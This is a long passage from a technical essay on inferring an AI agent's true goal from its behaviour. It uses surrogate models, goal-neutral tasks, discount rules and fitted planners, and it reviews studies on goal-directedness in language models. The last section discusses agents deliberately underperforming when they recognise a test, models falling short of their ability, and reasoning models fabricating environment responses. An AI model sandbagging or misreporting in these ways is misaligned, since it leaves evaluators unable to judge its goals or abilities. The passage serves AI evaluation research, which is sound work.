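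This reversal is uncertain because the 95% interval for the obstacle weight runs from 0.49 to 0.71. With these predictions, the obstacle test is the better choice whenever its weight is more than two thirds of the flat weight, which here means more than about 0.63. At 0.71, it gains 0.32 bits. The 200 neutral decisions in each domain therefore do not settle which test is better. If the estimates stayed the same, settling this with 95% confidence would take about 2,400 independent decisions in each domain. That would seldom be worth the effort, and running a few tests of each kind would take less. If the true weight is 0.60, choosing obstacle levels loses about 0.03 bits per test, and if it is 0.71, choosing flat levels loses 0.07.

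Under the power rule, the choice doesn't reverse, because a weight of 0.60 is a milder discount as a power than as a mixing proportion. To match the mixing rule on obstacle levels, the power would have to be 0.41. For predictions of 0.80 and 0.20 with the same weight, it would have to be 0.54. No single power matches the mixing rule for every prediction, so investigators can't use an agreement rate from neutral tasks as the power and would have to calibrate it separately.

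The rules differ most when the target does something to which the surrogates gave a very low probability. With a weight of 0.60 and two possible results, mixing lets one observation change the odds by at most a factor of 4, while the power rule has no such limit. The skilled target in the first section took a path to which the surrogate for C gave a probability of one in a million and the surrogate for R one in ten thousand, so the undiscounted odds for R were 100 to 1. A power of 0.60 reduces them to 16 to 1. If the path consisted of ten two-way decisions, a random agent would take it about once in a thousand runs. Mixing that figure with the surrogates' predictions for the whole path leaves odds of only 1.15 to 1, which is sensible when both surrogates have failed to predict the path.

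Mixing also has a weakness, because its result depends on $u$. If investigators think that an agent acting at random would make the detour on only 10% of obstacle levels, the odds after one detour are 8.7 instead of 3.3. They should therefore set $u$ using the same assumption about chance that they used to calculate the trust weight.

### How discounted designs have performed

Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the power rule in simulations where the assumed model was wrong in a known way. In one, an experimenter compared two groups by counting successes, but success rates varied more than the model allowed. Without a discount, the experimenter's intervals contained the true values far less often than they should have. When the experimenter chose the best design for each power, the average error fell from 0.106 with no discount to 0.071 at a power of about 0.12. It rose to 0.075 at a power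 of about 0.06, where the discount was too strong.

In the other simulation, the experimenter fits a line to data with more extreme values than the model expects. When the experimenter chose tests at random, discounting reduced the error from 0.68 to 0.46. Choosing the tests well reduced it more, from 0.68 to 0.257, and adding discounting then lowered it only to 0.247.

Strong distrust can also narrow the range of tests. In a version of the two-group problem with 100 participants, the discounted criterion put 41 of them in the first group when the power was 1, 18 when it was about 0.28, and none when it was about 0.15. The average error still fell, but an experimenter who observes no one in a group can't discover that the model is wrong there.

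*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) tests discounts on four problems. The one closest to goal inference is a simulation that learns an agent's preferences by asking it to choose between baskets of goods. A power of 0.6 gave low error there whether the model was right or wrong. When the model was wrong in a simulation of drug concentrations in patients, predictions made with a power of 0.2 got worse as data accumulated, and larger powers did better. The researchers handled outliers better when they replaced the likelihood with a different measure of fit, but that measure requires smoothly varying data, so it does not work for the choices between baskets or for an agent's choice between two actions.

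The simulations also found that using the discount both to choose tests and to interpret them gave better predictions than using it only for interpretation. This held in the drug problem and in a problem of locating hidden objects from contaminated signals. Barlas and colleagues note that few methods exist for setting the power before any data arrive. Goal-neutral tasks can help because investigators can run them before the first discriminating test.

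None of the simulations includes an agent whose skill makes it look as if it had a different goal.

### A fast route past the coin

Suppose the target agent has goal R and is more skilled than the surrogate for R. On an obstacle level, the direct route crosses a series of slow-moving platforms. An upper path avoids them and has the coin on it. The surrogate never learned the jump to the upper path, so it gives that path a probability of 0.05. The target takes the upper path on every run because that route is faster, and it collects the coin on the way.

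Each run now multiplies the odds for C by 3.3, even with the mixing rule and a weight of 0.60. The investigators become more than 99% sure of the wrong goal after four runs, instead of the two it would take without a discount. After ten runs, the discounted odds are about 177,000 to 1.

No positive trust weight can prevent this. If the surrogate for C gives a result a higher probability than the surrogate for R does, the result counts in favour of C under both discount rules, and a lower weight only reduces how much it counts. Both rules treat the target's departures from the surrogates as unrelated to its goal, but here the target departs from the surrogate for R in the same direction on every run, towards the coin. The ten runs also repeat a single error in the surrogate, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

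### Limiting evidence from one kind of level

Even in much simpler problems, repeated data can turn a small modelling error into a confident mistake. *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) describes a team testing whether an experiment succeeds exactly half the time. The true rate is half, but recording errors raise the observed rate to 51%. The standard Bayesian calculation favours the correct answer when there are few observations, but the probability of that answer falls to zero as observations accumulate.

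They propose a power that shrinks as the number of observations $n$ grows:

$$\zeta_n = \frac{1}{1+n/\alpha}$$

The data then count as $n\zeta_n$ observations, a number that never exceeds $\alpha$. In their example, tolerating an error of about two percentage points requires an $\alpha$ of 1,250. With that setting, however much data the team collects, the hypothesis that the true rate is one half remains probable if the observed rate is 51%, but not if it is 56%.

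Investigators can use the same formula to cap the evidence from one domain. If $\alpha$ is two runs and each discounted detour is worth odds of 3.3, one detour gives odds of 2.2, ten give 7.5, and the odds never exceed about 11. Each domain has its own cap, so evidence from different domains still adds up. The formula also reduces the weight of sound evidence, starting with the first run. Miller and Dunson acknowledge this as the main disadvantage of their method when the model turns out to be better than expected.

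Setting the cap is difficult. Miller and Dunson choose $\alpha$ from the size of the error they expect, measured as relative entropy (KL divergence). If a surrogate gives probability 0.05 to something the target always does, the relative entropy is $\ln 20$, or about 3. By their reasoning, $\alpha$ would then be one third of a run, and even undiscounted detours could never produce odds above 2.7. A cap strict enough for the upper path would therefore make the whole domain nearly useless. A looser cap can slow the growth of confidence, but investigators need another way to allow for an error this large.

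### Adding an unforeseen plan

Investigators can include the possible error as a third hypothesis, R′, alongside C and R. Under R′, the target's goal is to reach the right-hand end, but it has a plan that no surrogate found. Suppose they give C a prior probability of 0.5, R 0.4 and R′ 0.1. They also assume that an unforeseen plan passes the coin in half of all level layouts, and that in those layouts the target follows the plan as reliably as an agent with goal C would go for the coin.

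After a few detours on one layout, R is almost ruled out, and the odds of C over R′ are 10 to 1. More runs on that layout don't change these odds, because C and R′ both predict more detours. If the target also detours on a second layout, with the coin somewhere else, the odds rise to 20 to 1, because an unforeseen shortcut would have to pass the coin there too. Detours on five layouts in all raise them to 160 to 1. The investigators therefore learn more from five layouts than from any number of runs on one.

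The odds depend on the assumed numbers. If the game tends to place coins along fast routes, an unforeseen plan might pass the coin in 90% of layouts, and detours on five layouts would then leave the odds at only about 8.5 to 1. Investigators can estimate how common unforeseen plans are by counting how often, on neutral levels, the target takes a route that no surrogate predicted. They can also count how often these routes pass the places where the game usually puts coins.

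This hypothesis covers only unforeseen plans for R. An unforeseen plan for C, such as the long jump back to the ledge, needs its own entry.

### Testing in several domains

A surrogate's error in one domain may be absent in another. Flat levels have no platforms to avoid, so the target with goal R runs straight to the end, and each run counts in favour of R. After ten runs in each domain, the discounted odds are about 420,000 to 1 for R on flat levels and 177,000 to 1 for C on obstacle levels. Multiplying them gives 2.4 to 1 for R, which looks like an absence of evidence and can hide the conflict. Investigators should compare the two figures before multiplying them, because a conflict this strong means that at least one surrogate is wrong somewhere or that the true goal is missing from the list.

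Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, give a mathematical reason to spread tests out. They study a model that learns from selected tests and then makes predictions in ordinary conditions. If the model is wrong, their bound on its prediction error grows with the largest ratio of any kind of case's frequency in ordinary conditions to its frequency among the tests. If half of ordinary situations involve moving obstacles but only one test in twenty does, that ratio is at least 10. Choosing tests only for how informative they are can produce such an imbalance. The bound applies to predicting a number rather than choosing between goals, so it supports spreading tests out but doesn't provide a rule for dividing them up.

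They also propose a criterion that favors tests that are informative, are representative, and push the model's estimates in the direction opposite to its error. It did better in their experiments than criteria that left out one or more of these parts. But Barlas and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, found that it did much worse than other methods in their drug problem when the model was wrong.

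Spreading the tests across domains helps only if the surrogates' errors differ between them. Surrogates that trained on the same levels may have missed every upper path in the game, and then tests in five domains could all favour C for the same reason.

Investigators can also change a level so that the suspected route no longer serves both goals. In *Goal Elicitation Planning*, Amos-Binks and Cardona-Rivera describe an observer who blocks a square so that an agent has to show earlier where it is going. In their grid example, this reduces the number of steps an agent can take without revealing its destination from five to two. In the coin example, investigators could close the upper path just beyond the coin, so that only a target with goal C would have a reason to climb up there. The two-step limit in the grid example assumes that the agent's route is the shortest one or longer by only a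 limited amount. Closing the path likewise reveals the goal only if the target notices that it is closed.

### Negative controls

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they study the effects of treatments they can't assign at random. People who get a flu vaccine may already be healthier than people who don't, so a lower rate of illness among them could come from the vaccine or from their better health. A negative control is a comparison in which the treatment can't have an effect, so any apparent effect must come from something else.

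*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study that compared hospital admissions among vaccinated and unvaccinated seniors before and during the flu season. The vaccine can't prevent flu admissions before the flu arrives, but the association between vaccination and admission was almost the same in both periods. This suggests that the association came from differences in underlying health rather than protection by the vaccine.

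Goal-neutral tasks work the same way. A goal-neutral version of the obstacle level, with the coin moved to the right-hand end, can expose the error that discounting misses. If the target takes the upper path just as often when the coin is no longer there, the coin was not the reason for its detour. Agreement averaged over all obstacle levels could hide this. However, not every discriminating task has a goal-neutral version.

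*Negative controls and how to use them*, a guidance paper built on a framework by Lipsitch and colleagues, says that a control must have no causal connection with the treatment or outcome under study and must be subject to the same unmeasured differences. A well-matched neutral twin meets both conditions. The paper also advises researchers to write down the likely sources and direction of bias beforehand. Investigators who asked in advance how a skilled agent with goal R might end up touching the coin might have thought of the upper path.

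Passing such a check doesn't prove that the comparison is sound. *Negative controls*, a paper on their limits, explains that biases in opposite directions can cancel and make the result look clean, and that a control can show a bias that doesn't affect the main comparison. Similarly, moving the coin to the end might leave the upper path as fast as before but change where a monster patrols relative to the target's final jump. The target might then choose the lower route for a reason unrelated to the original level.

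### Calibration on known answers

Researchers can also use negative controls to judge how large an effect must be to take seriously. In empirical calibration, which Schuemie and colleagues developed for drug safety studies, researchers apply the same analysis to many pairs of drugs and outcomes that they believe have no causal link. The apparent effects in those pairs show how much error the method produces in practice. The researchers then compare a new result with the spread of those effects, instead of assuming that chance is the only source of error.

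Investigators can use neutral levels to calibrate the odds between goals. On a neutral level, any odds other than even reflect differences between the surrogates rather than the target's goal. If the odds exceed 10 to 1 in either direction on 12 of 100 neutral levels, then odds of 10 to 1 on a discriminating level are unremarkable, whatever posterior Bayes' rule gives. This calibration uses the surrogates' complete predictions, so it detects errors that a single agreement rate would miss. But it can't detect an error that appears only when the coin is off the direct route.

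Studies of expert judgement use a comparable method. In the approach associated with Roger Cooke, experts estimate the unknown quantities that a decision depends on. They also answer seed questions, whose answers the analysts know but the experts don't. When the analysts combine the estimates, they give more weight to experts who did well on the seed questions. Surrogates correspond to the experts, and goal-neutral tasks correspond to the seed questions.

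Cooke's method scores an expert on how often the true values fall where she said they would and on how narrow her ranges are. Both also matter for surrogates. A surrogate that gives each option in every two-way decision a probability of 0.5 may be right about how often the target jumps, but it can't help anyone identify the target's goal. The method also depends on seed questions that resemble the questions of interest. A surrogate's accuracy on flat levels is weak evidence of how well it predicts a target among moving platforms, just as an expert's accuracy about rainfall is weak evidence of her accuracy about earthquakes.

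## Fitting the surrogates to the target agent instead of discounting them

A target agent that always jumps too early in front of fast monsters disagrees with its surrogates on every level that has them. Under a discount rule, investigators would rely less on the surrogates there and learn less from those levels. But the neutral-task runs also show the early jumps, so investigators could use those runs to make the surrogates jump early too. If the correction were perfect, they could trust the surrogates fully. On the obstacle levels of the coin example, this would raise the expected gain from one test from 0.22 bits, at a trust weight of 0.60, to 0.71 bits.

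### Learning a planner from tasks with a known goal

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn an agent's planner from data instead of assuming one. Their planner is a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers approximate the steps of value iteration. It takes a map and a reward function, and it outputs a probability for every action in every square. Training can adjust either the network's weights or the rewards that go into it, so the algorithm has two steps:

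1. On tasks with a known reward function, hold the rewards fixed and adjust the weights until the network's output matches the agent's policy.
2. On the remaining tasks, hold the weights fixed and adjust the rewards until the output matches the agent's policy there.

The researchers tested this on random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven reward or penalty squares. They simulated twelve demonstrators: one optimal, five with biases such as giving in to nearby rewards or underestimating the risk of slipping, and six that were noisy versions of these. Each demonstrator supplied 8,000 policies, 7,000 with known rewards for the first step and 1,000 for the second. To score an inferred reward function, the researchers planned optimally for it and measured how much of the highest possible true reward the plan earned.

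They also trained the same kind of network to mimic either a noisily rational agent or an optimal one, and used those networks to infer rewards. The last column of the table comes from an exact planner, which assumes a near-optimal agent but computes values directly instead of learning to approximate them.

| Demonstrator | Learned planner | Assumed noisily rational | Assumed optimal | Exact planner |
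|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 89.5% | 79.7% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| Optimal | 86.9% | 73.9% | 87.3% | 98.1% |
| Optimal, with noise | 91.4% | 90.7% | 8.5% | 8.7% |
| Tempted by nearby rewards, with noise | 98.5% | 77.3% | 52.8% | 47.7% |

Learning the planner did best on average, but the approximation loses a lot of reward. For the optimal demonstrator, the learned planner recovered 86.9% of the possible reward and the exact planner 98.1%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning, but their full results are more mixed. The exact planner beat the learned one for all six demonstrators without noise, but for some of the noisy ones the exact planner recovered less than a tenth of the reward. An exact planner is the better choice when investigators know that the target plans almost perfectly. When they don't know, learning one is probably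 better.

Some of the loss also came from the particular method. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) leave out the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. On the same grids, their method came close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator and matched or beat the two-step algorithm in every condition. They suspect that the two-step algorithm loses accuracy because it first approximates the planner and then works backwards through the approximation.

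### Why a neutral task can stand in for a known goal

The first step of the two-step algorithm needs behaviour paired with the reward function that produced it. Investigators don't know the target agent's reward function, but they don't need to on a goal-neutral task. When the coin is at the right-hand end, they can label the target's run with the reward for either the coin (goal C) or the right-hand end (goal R). Either label is good enough, provided that the true goal is one of the candidates. The safest tasks for this are again those where the candidate rewards agree at every step.

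On neutral coin levels, the reward is always at the right-hand end, so a network can match the target by learning to run right regardless of the rewards it is given. It will then make the same prediction for C and R on every discriminating level. The original CoinRun agents learned to ignore the coin for much the same reason. This problem did not arise in the grid experiments because the rewards moved from grid to grid, so the network had to use them to predict anything.

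Investigators can prevent this by adding runs of other agents with known goals on levels where the coin moves around. They can also keep the part of the surrogate that responds to the goal unchanged and fit only a few parameters that describe its skill.

A network that maps behaviour directly to rewards cannot learn from neutral tasks, because the same behaviour is paired with every label. The method of Schwarzer and colleagues requires tasks where different goals lead to different behaviour and the goals are known. It also requires the behaviour in training to come from the same distribution as the behaviour in use. If investigators trained it on their surrogates' runs, they would reintroduce the competence gap.

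### Fitting a planning budget

A planning budget is a number that describes skill in this way. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, model an agent that runs a search, stops when its budget runs out, and acts on the best answer so far. The budget can vary from one decision to the next, so the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is an average over budgets:

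$$P(a\mid s) = \sum_b p(b)\,\pi_b(a\mid s, G)$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the policy that a search with budget $b$ produces for goal $G$, and $p(b)$ is how often the agent uses that budget. Fitting means choosing the $p(b)$ that makes the observed actions most probable. This takes little compute for any search that improves its answer step by step, because one run with the largest budget also produces the answers for all the smaller ones.

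Noise models such as Boltzmann rationality can't represent a search limit, because they make mistakes depend on how much value an action loses. A search-limited agent makes mistakes where the good option is hard to find. In the paper's example, an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one goes to the blue star when the route to the orange one takes more searching to find. An observer who ignored the search limit could conclude that the agent's preference had changed.

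For example, suppose that on some neutral levels only a planner looking at least six steps ahead can identify the safe move. A surrogate that looks four steps ahead picks the safe move half the time, and an eight-step surrogate picks it 95% of the time. The target picks it on 14 of 20 decisions. This record is about 125 times as likely under the four-step surrogate as under the eight-step one. It is about five times as likely under a mixture that looks eight steps ahead on 44% of decisions and four steps on the rest as it is under the four-step surrogate alone.

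With that mixture, the surrogate for C would miss 30% of the coins that take the same foresight to reach. If the fitted surrogate for R misses 45% of them, each miss multiplies the odds for R by 1.5, instead of by 9 as in the first section's example.

Jacob and colleagues tested their method in a maze with five exits of different value, on five simulated agents with search depths from 1 to 20. The method recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of their next actions, compared with 20% for a noise model and 16% for a search with a fixed depth of 20. The comparison favored the method because the researchers generated the data with the same kind of model they then fitted. They attribute its remaining errors to mistakes in the inferred rewards. The agents also chose actions partly at random, which no model could have predicted.

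Chess is a harder test, and closer to a goal-neutral benchmark, because the researchers assumed that all the players were trying to win. They trained a network on about 6 million human moves to evaluate positions and suggest moves, and then fitted only the search budget, using about 75,000 moves. The fitted model predicted 44.17% of moves, slightly more than a rival that adjusted how widely the search explores (43.77%) and imitation without search (42.06%). In a word game about colours, the budget model was no better than a noise model. Its accuracy was 84.0%, against 83.9% for the noise model, when the researchers grouped players by skill, and 82.7% against 83.5% when they grouped rounds by difficulty.

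The inferred chess budgets rose with the players' ratings, so they make sense as a measure of skill. But they also rose with the opponents' ratings and the time allowed per move. A budget therefore depends partly on the task, and investigators who fit one on short, easy neutral levels can't assume the target would use the same budget on long, hard ones.

Assuming the wrong planning budget can make goal inference less accurate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assumed planners that explored about 38 positions on average before acting. When the real agents explored only about 8, the true goal ranked first in 53% of maze problems instead of 73%, and in 70% of block-stacking problems instead of 87%. Fitting the planners to the agents would not recover the part of the drop that comes from erratic behaviour.

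Fitting a search budget takes much less data than fitting a whole planner, and runs on goal-neutral tasks are enough. But investigators need a search program that works in the environment and fails in roughly the same way as the target. Most trained policies run no explicit search, so for them the budget is an approximation that may not predict well.

### Imitating the target's own runs

Elhadad and colleagues rely more on fitting and make fewer assumptions. Their method, GRAIL, trains a policy for each candidate goal to imitate recorded runs of an agent pursuing that goal. It then compares a new run with each policy's predicted actions and picks the goal whose policy gives the closest match. The simplest version uses behavioural cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning with the state as input and the agent's action as output.

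In one test, agents in a nine-by-nine grid made pointless turns to the left and right before every action. Methods were scored by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. With six candidate goals and the first 30% of each path visible, cloning scored 0.84. A method that learned each goal's policy by trial and error, and so never learned the turns, scored 0.57. When the agents took the shortest path without these turns, trial and error did better, scoring 0.87 to cloning's 0.79. Each figure averages ten small test sets with standard deviations of 0.13 to 0.26, so the second difference is less certain than the first.

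The most striking result is harder to carry over to goal-neutral tasks. In another test, agents took shortest paths, but those heading for one goal went north first and those heading for the other went east first. This habit let cloning identify the goal every time from the first 20% to 40% of the path, while the trial-and-error method scored between 0.3 and 0.5, no better than chance with two goals. A goal-neutral task can't reveal such a habit, because it doesn't distinguish the two goals.

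GRAIL needs few demonstrations, seven per goal in the grid and 150 per goal for a simulated robot arm, but each must be labeled with the goal behind it. A neutral run fits all the labels equally well, so policies cloned from neutral runs alone would be identical for C and R and could not be used to tell them apart.

Investigators therefore need another source of labelled runs. They could train sister agents in the same way as the target but with different rewards. If the target is a language-model agent, they could also instruct it to pursue each goal in turn and record what it does. These demonstrations would reflect the target's own habits, as long as the agent follows the instruction and plans for an assigned goal as it would for its own. Investigators can test part of this assumption by checking whether the agent plays neutral tasks equally well with and without the instruction. Elhadad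 and colleagues assume a closed list of goals and an environment whose rules don't change, so whatever the source of the runs, the policies may fail on levels unlike those in the demonstrations.

### Starting from the target's base model

Sister agents resemble the target more closely if they start from the same network as the target. Many agents, including most language-model agents, begin as a base model, a network trained on general data before developers train it further for particular tasks. Investigators with access to the target's base model can copy it and give each copy one candidate goal. The copies then share the target's early knowledge and many of its blind spots, which a surrogate built from scratch would share only by chance.

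A surrogate can be given the goal in its prompt, which is quick and needs no training data. But a prompted base model lacks whatever the target learned in its later training, so it will usually be less competent. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* found that a trained agent's individual actions remained plausible under the original model. This suggests the gap may be small at each step, although small differences still add up over a long run.

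The alternative is to train each copy on the reward for its goal, using the target's own training procedure. This requires the base model's weights, the procedure and enough computing power to repeat it for each goal, so usually only the developer can do it. The training levels are also hard to choose. A copy trained to get the coin on the target's original levels may well learn to ignore it, as the original CoinRun agents did. Training on levels with scattered coins instils the intended goal but may also develop different skills. A reasonable compromise is to train all the copies on the original levels first, for skill, and then train each one more briefly on levels where the goals differ. The skills may not survive the second stage, so investigators should compare the copies with the target on neutral tasks, as they would any other surrogates.

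### When fitting does better than discounting

Fitting helps when the target differs consistently from its surrogates. Targets A and B, from the earlier comparison of scores, both agreed with their surrogate on 80% of decisions. A fitted surrogate can learn the two states in which A always does the opposite of what the original surrogate predicts, and then predict A perfectly. B's departures are random, so the best fitted surrogate for B can only give the expected action a probability of 80%. Mixing the original surrogate's prediction, weighted at 0.60, with a coin toss weighted at 0.40 also gives 80%, so fitting doesn't improve the predictions for B.

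Fitting can also repair errors that no positive trust weight could. For example, the surrogate for R fails to predict the fast upper path past the coin. If the target also takes that path on neutral levels, investigators can train the surrogate for R to predict it. Both surrogates then predict the upper path, so taking it is no longer evidence that the target is pursuing the coin.

Fitting works only if the surrogate can make the jump to the upper path. A search program whose model of the game omits the jump can't make it with any budget. A network that never learned the jump may copy the target's exact button presses on levels it has seen but fail on all others. The fitting procedure will still return its best setting, which might substitute a large amount of noise for the missing skill. Surrogates are easier to weaken than to strengthen, because investigators can cut a surrogate's budget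 or use an earlier stage of its training. Investigators should therefore start with surrogates at least as skilled as the target, and check that the weakened versions fail in the same places as the target.

Every candidate goal should get the same correction. This is easy with a planner that takes the goal as an input, because investigators can fit it once and then change only the goal. If each goal has its own surrogate, investigators need to fit them all to the same runs for the same length of time. They also need to exclude the runs used to discriminate between the goals. A flexible enough surrogate for either goal could learn to reproduce those runs, because investigators cannot separate a planner from its goal by observation alone.

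An unlisted goal is a bigger problem for fitting than for discounting. GPT-OSS-20B made detours towards useless keys on grids that were supposed to be neutral. Discounting would have lowered the trust weight on those grids and left a visible disagreement to investigate. A fitted surrogate would have learned the detours as a quirk of planning, and the surrogates for all the goals would then have predicted them. Investigators should examine the disagreements before they remove them by fitting.

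### Holding back neutral tasks

A surrogate with many adjustable parameters can match the neutral runs by memorising them. Its agreement with the target on those runs is then little evidence of how it will do on other tasks, and a trust weight based on that agreement will be too high. The usual remedy in machine learning is to set aside some neutral tasks, fit the surrogates to the rest, and measure the remaining competence gap only on the tasks set aside.

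Suppose the original surrogate agrees with the target on 80% of decisions on obstacle levels, which gives a trust weight of 0.60 when each decision has two options. After fitting, agreement rises to 96% on the levels used for fitting but to 85% on 60 held-back decisions. The 96% figure would give a trust weight of 0.92, while the 85% figure gives 0.70. The 95% interval around 0.70 runs from about 0.52 to 0.88, so it includes the original weight.

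Running the original surrogate on the same held-back decisions helps show whether fitting improved it. If only the fitted surrogate is right on seven decisions and only the original is right on four, the improvement could easily be chance. Investigators can then collect more neutral runs or go back to discounting the original surrogate. If the improvement is real, they should still discount the fitted surrogate by its held-back weight, because some of the gap remains.

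Investigators should either use a whole level for fitting or hold it back, because decisions from the same level resemble each other. The held-back levels should include neutral twins of the discriminating tasks, since these measure the gap where it will affect the inference. Holding back a whole domain, such as every level with high ledges, tests whether the correction carries over to skills that the fitting runs did not cover. If neutral tasks are scarce, investigators can divide them into five groups, fit five times with a different group left out each time, and average the results. If they keep adjusting the surrogate after seeing its score on the held-back tasks, they are fitting it to those tasks as well and will need new ones.

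Good predictions on held-out tasks do not guarantee that a surrogate still handles goals correctly. Shah and colleagues also tried learning the planner and the rewards together, with no known rewards and without first training the planner to be near-optimal. On new maps with the same rewards, this version predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, more than any other method they tested, but acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the possible reward. The exact planner predicted 26% of the actions but recovered 98.1% of the reward. High accuracy is hard to reach on these grids because several moves are often equally good.

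Known rewards prevent the worst of this, but neutral tasks supply them only in the sense that every candidate's label fits. So after fitting, investigators should also run the surrogates for C and R on discriminating levels, without the target, to check that the C surrogate still goes for the coin and the R surrogate still runs to the end. If the two now behave alike, the fitting has removed the difference in goals along with the difference in skill.

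## When the target agent's score misstates its ability

The target agent's score on goal-neutral tasks may understate its ability if it makes little effort or holds back because it recognises a test, or overstate it if the agent gets a high score without doing the task. If the agent then behaves differently on discriminating tasks, investigators have measured the wrong competence gap.

If the target is as careless on tasks that affect its goals as it is on goal-neutral tasks, its goal-neutral score is the right one to compare with the surrogates' scores, because investigators want to predict what it will do. The score is misleading if the target is careless only on the goal-neutral tasks.

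### Measuring effort against ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{J - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{able}} - J_{\text{random}}}$$

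As in the scaled return, $J$ is the agent's average total reward and $J_{\text{random}}$ is the average for a policy that acts at random. $J_{\text{able}}$ is the highest average that any policy with the agent's relevant abilities could achieve. The numerator is the agent's gain over random behaviour, and the denominator is the gain it would make by using those abilities fully. The formula therefore compares the agent with the best it could do, rather than with the best known policy. An agent that measures things badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its poor measurements allow.

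The researchers tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. An agent could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers set four main tasks and tested the abilities needed for each one separately.

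| Task | What the agent has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Listing the possible divisions, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | Solve the same problem and build the towers | The same three, plus building towers to order |
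| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | All five |

In Plan and Execute, the environment also replaced 20% of actions with random ones and interrupted 20% of its status updates with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

To find out what a model could have achieved, the researchers simulated an agent that made the model's own subtask errors but otherwise acted on its estimates as well as possible. For Information Gathering, the simulation has three steps:

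1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's runs.
2. Add to each height an error drawn at random from those the model made when estimating heights was its only task.
3. Choose the two blocks that now look tallest, and record their true combined height.

The average reward over 10,000 repetitions estimates what the model would get if it used its full ability. The baseline is the reward from choosing two blocks at random. The simulations for the other tasks combine more kinds of error. In Cognitive Effort, for example, the simulated agent considers only as many divisions as the model managed to list, misjudges their heights as the model did, and sometimes picks the wrong one.

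The researchers ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask with each number of blocks. Most models fell short of their measured ability, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they appeared to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, though the margin of error is too wide to be sure.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements. It took no more, and the towers it built were not the best available.

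A long conversation can make a language model perform worse, so Everitt and colleagues checked whether length explained the shortfall. They gave the Gemini models the subtasks one after another in a single conversation at least as long as the whole task. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, with Gemini 1.5 Flash an exception in some settings, so length did not fully explain the shortfall.

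The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which gives some support for measuring effort on one set of tasks and expecting similar effort on another. But all four tasks involved stacking blocks, and the researchers would like to see hundreds of tasks across tens of domains.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have published a replication on newer ones. Everitt's group also tried reasoning models, but these often made up the environment's responses, which made systematic testing difficult. The closest later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compares its model with an optimal planner rather than with the model's own measured abilities.

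Somewhat newer models show signs of weak exploration. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People explored gradually, while most of the models either stuck with one solution or did surprisingly badly. But the participants chose their own goals, so the result is weak evidence of how hard a model works on a goal it has been given.

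### Ability that a whole-task score hides

Subtask scores can show a competence gap that whole-task scores don't show. Suppose a neutral level requires the agent to time a run past a monster and then make a high jump, and a random policy never completes it. The target succeeds 90% of the time when each skill is tested separately, so it should complete 81% of the full levels if the failures are independent. It completes 54%, which gives a goal-directedness of 0.67.

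The surrogate succeeds 75% of the time on each separate test and completes 56% of the full levels, as expected from its abilities. The separate tests show a 15-point gap between the two planners in each skill, but their whole-level scores differ by only 2 points, which makes them look well matched. If the target plays more carefully on a discriminating level, it will do things that the surrogate can't predict.

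Investigators can also measure effort directly by counting an agent's measurements, checks and second attempts, and comparing the counts between the neutral and discriminating tasks. Similar counts suggest that the whole-task gap applies to both kinds of task, while much higher counts on the discriminating tasks are a reason to use the gap from the separate tests.

A goal-directedness above 1 means that investigators have underestimated the agent's ability, because an agent can't perform better than its ability allows. If the target completed 89% of the full levels, the value would be 1.10. With few runs, a value above 1 could be due to chance. Otherwise, the agent may have tried harder on the full level than on the separate tests, or the longer task may have given it time to notice and correct its mistakes. Everitt and colleagues mention both possibilities. In a platform game, the agent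 may also have found a route that avoids the high jump, in which case the level doesn't test the skills that investigators thought it did.

The measure also depends on the agent knowing how the parts of the task fit together. If it doesn't realize it should measure the blocks before stacking them, its low score reflects poor planning instead of low effort. Everitt's group read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although all of them needed a hint that their first idea for dividing the blocks might not be the best.

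Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They give the example of a stone in a maze with some cheese. The stone can't move, so its best possible behaviour is the same as random behaviour. They accept that allowing for ability could in theory handle such cases, but the formula gives the stone a goal-directedness of zero divided by zero.

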